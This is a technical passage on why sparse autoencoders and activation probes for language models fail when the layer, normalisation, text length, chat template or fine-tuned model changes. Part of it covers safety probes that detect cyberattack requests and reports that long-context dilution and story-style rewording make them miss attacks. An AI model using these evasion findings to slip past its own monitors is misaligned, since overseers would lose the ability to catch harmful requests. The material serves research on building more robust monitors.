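Another approach is to train one SAE on several layers from the start. *Efficient Training of Sparse Autoencoders for Large Language Models via Layer Groups* (Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari, 2024) groups the layers of Pythia-160M whose activations have the smallest angles between them, then trains one SAE per group, using between one and five groups. It leaves out the last layer, which was unlike all the others. Reconstruction was close to that of separate SAEs, even with a single SAE for all 11 remaining layers, and human annotators found its latents about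 as interpretable.

Lawson and colleagues trained a single TopK SAE per model on activations from all layers, for models of up to 3 billion parameters. The fraction of variance unexplained was about 0.08 to 0.11 on the Pythia models, 0.21 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.30 on Llama 3.2 3B. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.40 to 0.57 on the Pythia models and by 1.48 on Gemma 2 2B. These SAEs had only 32 active latents per token, which limits how good the scores could be.

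They found that, over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers. On any single token, though, a latent was usually active at just one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. A latent's spread across layers for a single token was only about 1–10% of its spread over all tokens.

A dictionary can contain directions that matter at many layers, but the latents active for a given token can change from one layer to the next. Someone who reads activations from the wrong layer may see sensible latents that belong to an earlier or later stage of the computation. First translating every layer with a tuned lens left the findings broadly similar, so a simple change of coordinates between layers does not explain them.

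This shows that layers share enough structure for a dictionary trained on several of them to work on each, but not that an SAE trained on one layer will work on the next.

### How folding and centring change activations

Even at the right hook point, a library may return different activations from those the tool was trained on. For example, TransformerLens can rewrite a model's weights to make some analyses easier. Each change cancels out later in the network, so the model's predictions stay the same, but activations between a change and the point where it cancels out differ from the original model's.

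Folding moves the gain of a normalisation layer into the next weight matrix. LayerNorm computes

n = (x − mean(x)) / std(x)

y = γ ⊙ n + β

where γ is the learned gain, β is a learned constant vector and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The next component applies a matrix W and a bias b to y. Rearranging gives

W(γ ⊙ n + β) + b = (W·diag(γ))n + (Wβ + b)

The library replaces W with W·diag(γ), which multiplies each column by the matching gain, and replaces b with Wβ + b. It then removes γ and β from the normalisation layer. The result is the same, but the vector entering the attention or MLP block is now n instead of y. The residual stream doesn't change, so folding alone can't harm an SAE that reads it.

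Centring does change the stream. The library subtracts a mean from the weights that write to the stream, so that every vector they write has a mean of zero. A stream of (5, 1, 3) becomes (2, −2, 0). LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway, so its output before the gain is (1.22, −1.22, 0) for both vectors.

RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean. It turns (5, 1, 3) into (1.46, 0.29, 0.88), but it turns the centred version, (2, −2, 0), into (1.22, −1.22, 0). Centring would therefore change the model's predictions, so the loading code that Lieberum and colleagues provide for Gemma 2 switches it off, with a comment that centring is valid only for LayerNorm.

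For a probe trained on the raw stream, centring changes the score by

−mean(x) · (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_d)

If the entries of an activation average 0.1 and the probe's weights add up to 5, the score falls by 0.5. A fall of that size nearly halved recall in the earlier example. If the mean differs between tokens, so does the change in score, which can make the ranking less accurate. A probe whose weights add up to zero is unaffected. The same formula, with an encoder row in place of w, gives the change in an SAE latent's pre-activation.

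TransformerLens has two more settings of this kind. The first moves the constant part of attention's value vectors into a later bias. Value vectors are the vectors that a head copies between tokens. A head's attention weights add up to one, so the constant passes through the head unchanged, and removing it shifts the head's output by the same vector at every token. An SAE trained on head outputs would have the constant-shift problem described earlier. The second setting centres the matrix that produces the final scores, which shifts all the scores at a given token position by the same amount and leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

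| Setting | Activations that change in a LayerNorm model | Activations that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fold gains | Normalised inputs to attention and the MLP | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output |
| Centre writing weights | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | Normalised inputs |
| Fold value biases | Value vectors, head outputs | Residual stream |
| Centre final scores | None before the scores | All activations in the layers |

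These equivalences are exact in theory, but rounding makes them approximate in practice. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to only a few of many sub-networks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones are chosen. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* therefore advises users of these models to skip weight processing.

### What changed in TransformerLens 3

The older loading function, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, folds and centres by default. Version 3 replaces it with TransformerBridge. In the release announcement of 17 April, *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) describes weight processing in TransformerBridge as "opt-in" and tells users who depend on it to call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading. The old function still works in version 3, so two people using the same version of the library can get different activations from the same model.

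The old default centres GPT-2's residual stream, and the new default leaves it raw. Upgrading therefore corrects the input to an SAE trained on the raw stream, but it breaks a previously working analysis if the SAE was trained on the centred stream.

According to SAELens, most SAEs are in the first group, so the new default should fix more analyses than it breaks. But some SAEs may well be in the second. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* describes an option for passing settings to the old loading function during training, and says it is "often best" to switch centring off. Someone who kept the default could have trained their SAE on centred activations. SAEs published through SAELens usually come with a `cfg.json` file that records the training settings, so users can check whether centring was on.

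TransformerLens' documentation recommends compatibility mode for circuit analysis with the older hook names, but its table of when to switch the mode on doesn't mention SAEs. For GPT-2, the mode also centres the residual stream, which is wrong for an SAE trained on raw activations. The option `no_processing=True` keeps the older hook names without changing the weights.

It's also unclear whether the older names need compatibility mode. The TransformerLens migration guide shows `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` working without it, but according to the compatibility page, the older names work only in that mode.

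Compatibility mode rewrites the loaded weights in place, and only reloading the model restores the raw ones. In a notebook, someone could run an SAE correctly, switch on compatibility mode for a different analysis, then run the SAE again and get different latents from the same code.

### Gemma Scope's transcoders

Loading a model without processing, as is generally advised, can give Gemma Scope's transcoders the wrong input. Lieberum and colleagues folded the gain of the RMSNorm before each MLP into the MLP's input weights, then trained the transcoders on the RMSNorm's output. In the unprocessed model, the vector entering the MLP still includes the gain.

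For example, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, its value before the MLP is x = (7, 1), and the gain is γ = (0.5, 3).

1. The root mean square of x is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, so dividing by it gives n = (1.4, 0.2).
2. In the unprocessed model, the gain turns this into (0.7, 0.6), which enters the MLP.
3. An MLP neuron with input weights (1, 2) computes 0.7 + 1.2 = 1.9.
4. After folding, the neuron's weights are (0.5, 6) and its input is (1.4, 0.2), so it computes 0.7 + 1.2 = 1.9 again.

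The MLP gives the same output in both versions, but a transcoder does not, because nobody folded the gain into its encoder. Suppose latent A has encoder weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 1.0, latent B has encoder weights (0, 1) and a threshold of 0.5, and neither has a bias.

| Input to the transcoder | Vector | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folded, as in training | (1.4, 0.2) | 1.4 | 0 |
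| Unfolded | (0.7, 0.6) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Raw residual stream | (7, 1) | 7.0 | 1.0 |

With the unfolded input, A switches off and B switches on. The gain has shortened the vector and turned it by about 32°. If the transcoder was perfect on the correct input and its two decoder vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, its squared error is now 1.4² + 0.6² = 2.32, which is worse than the 1.96 from outputting zero. The raw stream instead makes A five times too strong and also switches B on. The factor of five is the root mean square of this token's activation, so it varies between tokens.

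Lieberum and colleagues provide code that loads Gemma 2 with folding on and centring off, which gives the correct input. In TransformerLens 3, the same settings are arguments to `enable_compatibility_mode`. A hook inside the RMSNorm, after the division and before the gain, would also give the right vector. In Gemma 2, only the norms before attention, before the MLP and at the end of the model can be folded. The norms after attention and after the MLP can't be, because their output goes straight into the residual stream rather than a weight matrix.

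### Scale factors

Many SAE developers divide all activations by one constant before training. Raw activation lengths can differ by orders of magnitude between hook points, and rescaling lets developers reuse the same training settings. Lieberum and colleagues chose a constant C for each hook point that made the average squared length equal to 1. During training, a latent was active when

W_enc(x/C − b_dec) + b_enc > θ

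Multiplying both sides by C gives

W_enc x + C(b_enc − W_enc b_dec) > Cθ

The published SAEs store the second version, which is why they accept raw activations.

A user can therefore make two mistakes by repeating steps that the stored parameters already account for. The first is to divide the input by C again, which makes it far too small. If C is 50, a dot product of 3.0 becomes 0.06, and a latent with a stored threshold of 1.0 switches off. The second is to subtract the stored decoder bias, b_dec, from the input. Many SAEs need this step, but here the stored encoder bias already includes it, so subtracting again lowers latent i's pre-activation by e_i·b_dec.

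Storing the constant in the weights also changes the units of the latents. If C is 50, a strength of 0.2 in the training version corresponds to 10 in the published version. Using a steering strength from one version with the other would therefore add a vector 50 times too long or too short.

Developers don't agree on the target length either. Lieberum and colleagues compare their rule with Anthropic's, which scales activations to an average length of √d, where d is the model's width. For Gemma 2 2B, d is 2,304 and √d is 48, so activations scaled by the two rules differ in length by a factor of roughly 48. In SAELens, the `normalize_activations` setting determines how the library scales activations before they enter the SAE, and its guide recommends `expected_average_only_in` to match Anthropic's setup.

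The two rules also respond differently to outlier tokens. Suppose 999 tokens have activations of length 1 and a start token has one of length 100. The average length is 1.10, but the square root of the average squared length, which Gemma Scope uses, is 3.32. Without the start token, both would be 1. Anyone who recomputes the constant on new text therefore needs to leave out start tokens, as Lieberum and colleagues did.

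### Normalising each token separately

Some SAEs scale each token's activation by a different amount. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* offers both raw and layer-normalised SAEs for two of its layers. The raw versions take unnormalised activations, while the layer-normalised versions rely on SAELens to normalise each activation before encoding and reverse this after decoding. At layer 15, the two SAEs have almost identical final training errors (0.303 and 0.305). They also have the same number of latents and the same k, so their shapes would not stop someone from confusing them.

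If a researcher copies the weights of the layer-normalised version into their own code but forgets the normalisation, the SAE may select the wrong 64 latents. The encoder's biases were learned for vectors of length 64. A raw activation of length 6.4, for example, produces dot products a tenth of the proper size, while the biases stay the same.

Used correctly, these SAEs avoid some of the problems above. Normalising each token's activation vector removes any overall change in its length. It also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, so the encoder gets the same input whether or not TransformerLens has centred the stream. The same should be true of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, because they need the same kind of preparation.

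### Standardisation stored with a probe

A probe's preprocessing is often a separate object in the code, which makes it easy to lose. Tsatsos standardised each entry of the activation before training. With m_i and s_i as the mean and standard deviation of entry i over the training prompts, the probe computes

score = Σ w_i(x_i − m_i)/s_i + b

Transferring a probe trained on standardised activations means transferring the means m and standard deviations s used to standardise them, as well as the probe's weights w and bias b. Applying w and b directly to raw activations amounts to using a different probe. To avoid this, a researcher can build the standardisation into the probe by replacing each w_i with w_i/s_i and b with b − Σ w_i m_i/s_i. The new probe accepts raw activations and gives the same scores as the original did on standardised ones.

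A less obvious mistake is to compute new means and standard deviations from the target data. This may correct a shift between models, but the probe is no longer frozen, and its scores depend on which prompts are in the batch. Suppose half the training prompts were harmful, and the average scores were b + 1 for harmful prompts and b − 1 for harmless ones, where b is the probe's bias. If 90% of a new batch is harmful, subtracting that batch's mean lowers the averages to b + 0.2 and b − 1.8, even if the model hasn't changed. The probe would then miss a larger share of the harmful prompts.

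Standardisation also matters when researchers compare the directions of two probes or two models. Tsatsos divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations before measuring the angle between their safety directions. Using each model's own standard deviations instead changed the cosine by at most 0.013 at the layers he used. Without scaling, the cosines for one pair of models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he held out, because a few very large entries dominated the result.

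## What if the text changes and the model does not?

A tool can fail on text that differs from its training text, even when the model, hook point and normalisation are right. Longer documents, new tasks and chat formatting all change a model's activations, even though its weights stay the same. Tests that keep the model fixed show how much a change of text alone can worsen a tool's performance.

### SAEs that failed after 128 tokens

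*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, February 2024) describes 12 SAEs for GPT-2, one for the residual stream entering each layer. Bloom trained each on 300 million tokens of web pages from the OpenWebText dataset. Replacing the stream at any one layer with its SAE's reconstruction raised GPT-2's loss from 3.3 to at most 3.57.

Another researcher, who had trained SAEs for a Pythia model, tested two of Bloom's SAEs with different code and got much higher losses:

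| Layer | Loss reported by Bloom | Replication | Replication on OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 5.95 | 6.45 |
| 7 | 3.45 | 4.29 | 4.38 |

The replicator thought that Bloom might have counted padding tokens, which are filler and could have made his losses look too good. Bloom suspected that the replicator had used a different dataset or the wrong hook point, since Bloom's SAEs take the residual stream entering a layer. But switching to OpenWebText made the replicator's losses slightly worse, and the replicator had already checked that the activations matched those from TransformerLens.

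A third researcher, Logan Riggs, found the cause. The SAEs worked well on the first 128 tokens of a text and much worse after that. Bloom had tested them on sequences of 128 tokens, while the replicator had used texts of any length. When the replicator stopped at 128 tokens, the results matched Bloom's. The configuration page for one of the SAEs, Neuronpedia's *6-RES-JB*, lists a context size of 128, so users can find the limit if they know to look for it.

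The SAEs' other scores showed little sign of the problem. On OpenWebText, the replicator measured an L0 of 15 at layer 1, almost the same as Bloom's 14.7. The SAE still explained 95% of the variance there, even though splicing it into the model nearly doubled the loss.

### Why length matters more for some models

The replicator's own SAE for Pythia-70M was also trained on sequences of at most 128 tokens, but it kept working on longer ones. The researchers thought this was most likely because the two models represent position differently.

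GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position in the text and adds it to the token's embedding before the first layer:

x_0 = token embedding + position vector

The position vector is therefore part of the residual stream. An SAE trained on 128-token sequences learns to reconstruct only the first 128 of these vectors. At position 500, the stream contains a vector that the SAE was not trained to reconstruct, which is the "new content" problem described earlier. This may also be why the damage was worse at layer 1 than at layer 7, since by layer 7 more layers have added to the stream alongside the position vector.

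Pythia uses rotary position encodings, which rotate the query and key vectors inside each attention head by an angle that depends on position. The match between two tokens therefore depends on how far apart they are. The model adds no position vector to the residual stream, so activations at position 500 can look much like those at position 100.

Nobody in the discussion isolated this cause with a controlled experiment. The Pythia SAE was also trained on left-padded sequences of varying length, which might have helped. One participant guessed that GPT-2's SAEs failed because of the combination of learned position vectors and short training sequences, and that changing either would have prevented the failure.

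A later test on a rotary model fits this explanation. *Llama Scope* (2024) trained SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B on sequences of 1,024 tokens. On 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens, the reconstruction error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. Some of both increases may come from the documents' content rather than their length. The test measured only squared error and L0, the scores that looked fairly normal in the GPT-2 case, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect on the model's loss.

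### Probes on very long prompts

A probe can also fail on long prompts, even if the activation at every token resembles those it was trained on. A probe that monitors whole prompts has to combine many token scores into one, and a way of combining them that works on a short prompt may fail on a long one.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data contained short prompts and multi-turn conversations but no very long prompts. The team made long test prompts by placing a request before, after or among several code repositories, for a total length close to the model's limit of about a million tokens.

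The simplest probe averages the scores of all n tokens:

score = (1/n) Σ w·x_j

Suppose a probe scores harmful tokens +5 and harmless tokens −1, and flags a prompt if the average score is above 0. A 200-token prompt with 100 harmful tokens averages +2, so the probe flags it. If the same 100 tokens are in a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.999 and the probe misses them.

An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but this may not be enough. Even if each harmful token in the example gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, the harmful tokens make up only 10% of the total weight. The score is then about −0.4, so the probe misses the attack again.

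Taking the highest token score instead of an average avoids this dilution but increases false positives. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm, but a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance (assuming the tokens are independent). Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe takes the maximum for each of several heads and adds these up. Their preferred probe computes an attention-weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. This keeps a short attack from being diluted and makes a single stray token less likely to trigger a false alarm.

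| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Attention over ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |

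The linear probe's miss rate was only about five percentage points higher than the windowed probe's on short attacks, but 96 points higher on long ones. The team chose thresholds on short prompts, as a developer without long examples would have to. Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes trigger too often on long prompts, but theirs flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed most of the long attacks. This pattern fits dilution better. Taking the maximum does cause false alarms, and a version of MultiMax with 20 heads flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

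Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The windowed probe came close without any long training data.

Neither approach solved the other kinds of shift. The windowed probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attacks as stories, the windowed probe missed 42%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 21%. A better way of combining tokens can't help if the rewording changes the tokens' scores.

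### Probes on new tasks and datasets

Text can also change in content while staying about the same length. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. They trained more than 2,000 probes, mostly on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They kept the amount of training data the same but made the data less and less like the test data.

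Their metric, the prediction-rejection ratio, measures how much the remaining answers improve when the least certain ones are rejected first. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. These are the results for one type of probe, a small neural network, on short answers from Llama:

| Training data | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Many other datasets, including some for the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 |
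| One other dataset for the same task | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Several datasets for a different task | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The probability that Llama assigned to its own answer scored 0.57 without any training. This beat the middle-layer probe everywhere except on the probe's own dataset. On long answers, the probe scored 0.32 on its own dataset and at most 0.12 on the others.

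The size of the drop depends partly on how researchers judge correctness. The main results in the table use an automatic score of factual consistency, and there the middle-layer probe fell from 0.63 to 0.35 on a different task. When Stacey and colleagues used a language model as the judge instead, it fell from 0.68 to 0.48.

When the text changes, the activations still contain the information a probe needs. Linear probes trained separately on each dataset could predict correctness well, but a probe trained on one dataset did badly on another because the relationship between correctness and the activations had changed.

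Some design choices mattered little on the original dataset but a lot elsewhere. A probe on the last token of the answer scored 0.57 on its own dataset and 0.09 on a different task, while averaging over all the answer's tokens scored 0.58 and 0.25 (all scores are means over both models). Averaging failed badly on Gemini's long prompts, and it probably did better here because these answers are short enough that little gets diluted. Neither method is therefore robust in general.

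Stacey and colleagues also tried relying more on the model's own probabilities the further an example was from the training data. On short answers from Llama, this scored at least 0.57 in every setting. It didn't help with long answers, where those probabilities were no better than chance.

A larger and more varied training set does not remove the problem. For *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) collected 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets and trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recognise malicious ones. When they split the prompts at random, so that every dataset could appear in both training and testing, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.998. When they instead trained on 28 datasets and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset, the linear probe's average AUC was 0.814. The best of five probe designs averaged 0.918.

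These averages cover only the seven datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts, since AUC needs both. The other 22 contain just one kind, so a probe can often classify a prompt correctly by recognising which dataset it came from. This probably helps explain the near-perfect score on the random split. David and colleagues conclude that their probes had learned a mixture of the user's intent and surface features of particular datasets.

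Accuracy at a fixed threshold varied even more. On one held-out set of harmless conversations about using software tools, all five probes wrongly flagged more than 97% of the conversations. One probe's AUC averaged 0.844 within individual held-out datasets but was only 0.747 on the pooled prompts. Its scores weren't comparable between datasets, so no single threshold can suit them all. Thresholds also fail to transfer from XSTest to OR-Bench, two benchmarks that test whether a system wrongly rejects harmless prompts.

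### How an SAE depends on its training text

An SAE has a limited number of latents, and training allocates them to whatever reduces its error on the training text. Concepts that are rare in that text may not get a latent of their own.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested this with the model held fixed. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat with identical settings, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens. One used the Pile, a collection of mostly web text, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a set of conversations with chatbots. They then tested each SAE on both kinds of text:

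| Training text | Test text | L0 | FVU | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

On both chat and Pile text, the SAE trained on the other kind used more latents but reconstructed the activations less well. Compared with the SAE trained on the same kind of text, the chat SAE more than doubled the rise in loss on the Pile, and the Pile SAE increased it by about 30% on chat. Loss recovered barely showed these differences, staying between 94% and 97%.

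The gap was larger for a single concept. Earlier research had found that a chat model's refusal of requests is controlled by a direction in its activations, the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Kissane and colleagues passed both sets of activations through each SAE and took the difference again. The chat SAE's result was much closer to the original direction. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to approximate the direction better than one latent from the chat SAE. Their explanation is that text about harm is common in the Pile but harmful instructions are rare, so a latent for them would have done little to reduce the Pile SAE's training loss.

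They also trained SAEs on the base version of the model. One trained on chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model with the Pile. So for refusal, training on chat text mattered more than training on the chat model. But the study used one small model, one SAE design and a single SAE for each combination, and they measured the general scores on only 20 text samples.

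Using only one SAE for each combination makes it harder to compare individual latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Two SAEs trained on different texts would therefore have many different latents even if the text had no effect. To show that the text is responsible, researchers need to show that SAEs trained on different texts differ more than SAEs trained on the same text with different random seeds.

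Later work supports training on text from the domain of interest. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs only on medical text and found their latents more specific and more interpretable than Gemma Scope's medical latents. SAEs specialised in this way probably perform worse outside their domain, as the chat SAE did on the Pile.

The amount of text needed depends on what the SAE is for. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on three models, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Reconstruction often came close to its final level with far less than the full amount, but the latents kept becoming more reproducible as the data grew. A short training run on new text may therefore be enough for good reconstruction, but not for conclusions about particular latents. In the same experiments, random samples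 generally gave better reconstruction, while samples chosen for diversity often gave more interpretable latents.

Some researchers had hoped that SAE latents would capture concepts more generally than a probe trained on a few labelled datasets, and so transfer better to new text. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on harmful prompts unlike those in the training data. Linear probes did better than SAEs, and partly because of this result, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2 SAEs for latents that track whether a question can be answered, across a range of datasets. Here too, probes on the residual stream outperformed the latents.

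### Chat templates and special tokens

Chat models receive text in a template, with special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. As with start markers, an SAE trained on plain documents hasn't learned to reconstruct the activations at these tokens.

Template tokens can carry a lot of information, because by the end of the user's turn the model has processed the whole request and is about to answer. In Kissane and colleagues' chat SAE, the three latents that contributed most to the refusal direction were all active on template tokens, two at the end of harmful requests and one at the end of harmless requests.

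Adding the template to ordinary documents doesn't fully solve the problem. The team had put every Pile document inside the template as a user's instruction, so the Pile SAE had trained on the same special tokens. Its top latent for the refusal direction was active on template tokens too, but often at the end of the assistant's answer rather than the user's request. The second latent was active on line breaks and some template tokens, often in text about chemistry. The Pile SAE had learned to represent the template, but its training data contained few harmful requests.

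Standard scores often leave these positions out. Lieberum and colleagues excluded start, end and padding tokens from both Gemma Scope's training data and its scores. Someone studying refusal in a chat model would need to measure FVU separately on the template tokens, because a good average over ordinary text can hide poor reconstruction there.

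## Do SAEs trained on a base model work on its chat version?

SAEs trained on a base model usually reconstruct the chat model's activations nearly as well as SAEs trained on the chat model, at least in the middle of the network. It is less clear whether their latents mean the same thing in both models.

### The first test

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained on a base model work on its chat version, using the Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5-0.5B and Gemma v1 2B pairs. For each pair, they trained one SAE on the base model and one on the chat model, both with an L1 penalty and at the same hook point in the middle of the residual stream. They trained and tested every SAE on the Pile without a chat template, so that only the model changed. They left out activations with unusually large norms, which made up less than 1% of the total.

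These are the results for Mistral-7B:

| SAE trained on | Applied to | L0 | Explained variance | Rise in loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 68.1% | 0.12 | 98.71% |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 | 99.01% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 | 98.85% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 52.6% | 0.28 | 96.82% |

The base SAE recovered almost as much loss on the chat model as the chat SAE did. The team took this as a sign that the two models' residual streams are very similar, and that researchers could probably use base SAEs to interpret and steer chat models.

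### Why loss recovered makes the gap look small

The intact chat model had a loss of 1.70 on this text, and setting the activations to zero raised it to 10.37. Loss recovered therefore measures the damage from splicing against a range of 8.67:

base SAE: 1 − 0.10/8.67 = 98.8%

chat SAE: 1 − 0.08/8.67 = 99.1%

The small differences from the table come from rounding. The base SAE raised the loss by 25% more than the chat SAE did, but this difference changed the score by only about 0.2 points. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing the residual stream is a very unrealistic baseline.

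The other columns show a larger gap. The base SAE used 25% more latents per token than the chat SAE but left more of the variance unexplained (39.1% vs. 30.8%). Using more latents normally improves reconstruction, so a rise in both latents and unexplained variance is a sign of mismatch.

The team also tested the SAEs on about 50 instructions with answers written by the chat model. The intact model's loss on the answers was only 0.16. The chat SAE raised it by 0.30 and the base SAE by 0.33, roughly tripling it in both cases, though both SAEs still recovered more than 97% of the loss. The base SAE nearly matched the chat SAE mainly because neither did very well on these answers. Both had been trained on the Pile, which is a different kind of text.

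On Qwen's chat model, the base SAE explained less of the variance than the chat SAE (59% against 76%) but raised the loss by less (0.24 against 0.43). This may be because chat training had made Qwen worse at predicting the Pile, increasing its loss from 2.29 to 2.99. An SAE that drops some of what chat training added might bring the predictions closer to the base model's. If so, the smaller rise in loss would be a result of the base SAE's errors.

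The same problem affects tests on user messages. Splicing the base SAE into Qwen's chat model at those token positions lowered the loss from 4.20 to 3.69. But chat training doesn't teach a model to predict what users write, so a lower loss on user messages isn't evidence of a better reconstruction.

### Outlier tokens and the failure on Gemma

The base SAEs could not reconstruct the activations with outlier norms. In Mistral's chat model, these were only about 0.2% of activations, nearly all at start tokens and line breaks. Including them raised the base SAE's mean squared error more than 500-fold and lowered its explained variance from 61% to 32%. The increase in loss went only from 0.10 to 0.14.

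Qwen did worse. Including the outliers lowered its explained variance from 59% to −160% and increased the rise in loss from 0.24 to 0.70. Splicing a base SAE into every position of a transcript will probably give results closer to these than to the figures that exclude outliers, although briefly training the SAE further on the chat model fixed most of the problem.

On Gemma v1 2B, transfer failed even without the outliers:

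| SAE trained on | Applied to | L0 | FVU | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 60 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Base | Chat | 219 | 16 | 6.99 |
| Base | Base | 39 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Chat | Base | 6,928 | 2,663 | 96.19 |

On the chat model, the base SAE had 16 times the squared error of always predicting the mean activation. The chat SAE did far worse on the base model, and about a fifth of its 32,768 latents were active on an average token.

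The weights of Gemma's base and chat versions differ far more than those of other fine-tuned models and their bases, which makes the failure on Gemma less surprising. But it also shows that the amount of change between a base model and its chat version varies widely. Tests on Mistral and Qwen alone would have given no reason to expect the Gemma result.

### Gemma 2 9B

Gemma 2 did not have this problem. Lieberum and colleagues generated 1,024 answers with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and spliced in residual-stream SAEs trained on the base and chat models. The base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than the chat SAEs did. This test is closer to practical use than the one on the Pile, because the chat model wrote the text.

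The gap in FVU was again larger than the gap in loss. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly reweights old features but also adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. Missing these new features would raise an SAE's FVU but barely affect the loss.

To check whether a difference in scale could explain the gap, they also rescaled the chat model's activations to the base model's average norm. L0 fell, but the trade-off between L0 and FVU became very slightly worse. Larger activation norms can therefore cause part of a rise in L0 on a chat model, but rescaling the activations does not necessarily improve the reconstruction.

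Activation scale might also help explain the asymmetry in Mistral's results. The base SAE had more active latents on the chat model than on the base model (126 against 95), while the chat SAE had fewer on the base model than on the chat model (72 against 101). Chat activations with larger norms would produce this pattern, because they would push more latents over their thresholds.

### Models fine-tuned for one task

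*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a 2024 project, tested base-model SAEs on two models that were each fine-tuned for a single task. One was Mistral-7B fine-tuned on maths problems. The other was the chat version of Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned on Python code, so it was two rounds of training away from the base model. The team tested both on the SAEs' original training text and again removed outliers.

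| Model | L0 | Explained variance | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 83 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B, maths | 90 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Gemma v1 2B, base | 54 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Gemma v1 2B, chat then Python | 85 | −10.27 | 4.21 |

The similarity of the activations matched these results. On the same tokens, the cosine similarity between base and fine-tuned activations averaged 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. Two pairs of models are too few to show how reliably cosine similarity predicts transfer, or how high it needs to be.

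The team also compared how strongly about 1,000 individual latents per model activated on the same tokens before and after fine-tuning. The correlation averaged 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. Around 10% of Gemma's latents still had a correlation above 0.8, which the team says could be a real effect or noise. A few latents might therefore remain usable in an SAE that has become useless for reconstruction. But correlation ignores a constant change of scale, so a latent could have a high correlation even if its activations had doubled.

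In a sample of 256,000 tokens, nearly half of Gemma's latents (48%) were never active on the base model, compared with only 0.1% after fine-tuning. Most of the latents that became active were weak, with a maximum strength of 1.1 across the 100 that the team examined. Someone who listed the newly active latents without checking their strength would get a long list and might mistake it for a list of concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

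Neither model was tested on the task it had been fine-tuned for. The good result for Mistral is therefore weak evidence of how well the SAE would work on maths problems, where the model probably changed most.

### The deepest layers

Most of these tests used one layer near the middle of the network. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared several depths in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. They trained TopK SAEs on the base and instruction-tuned versions with identical settings, then spliced both sets of SAEs into the instruction-tuned version.

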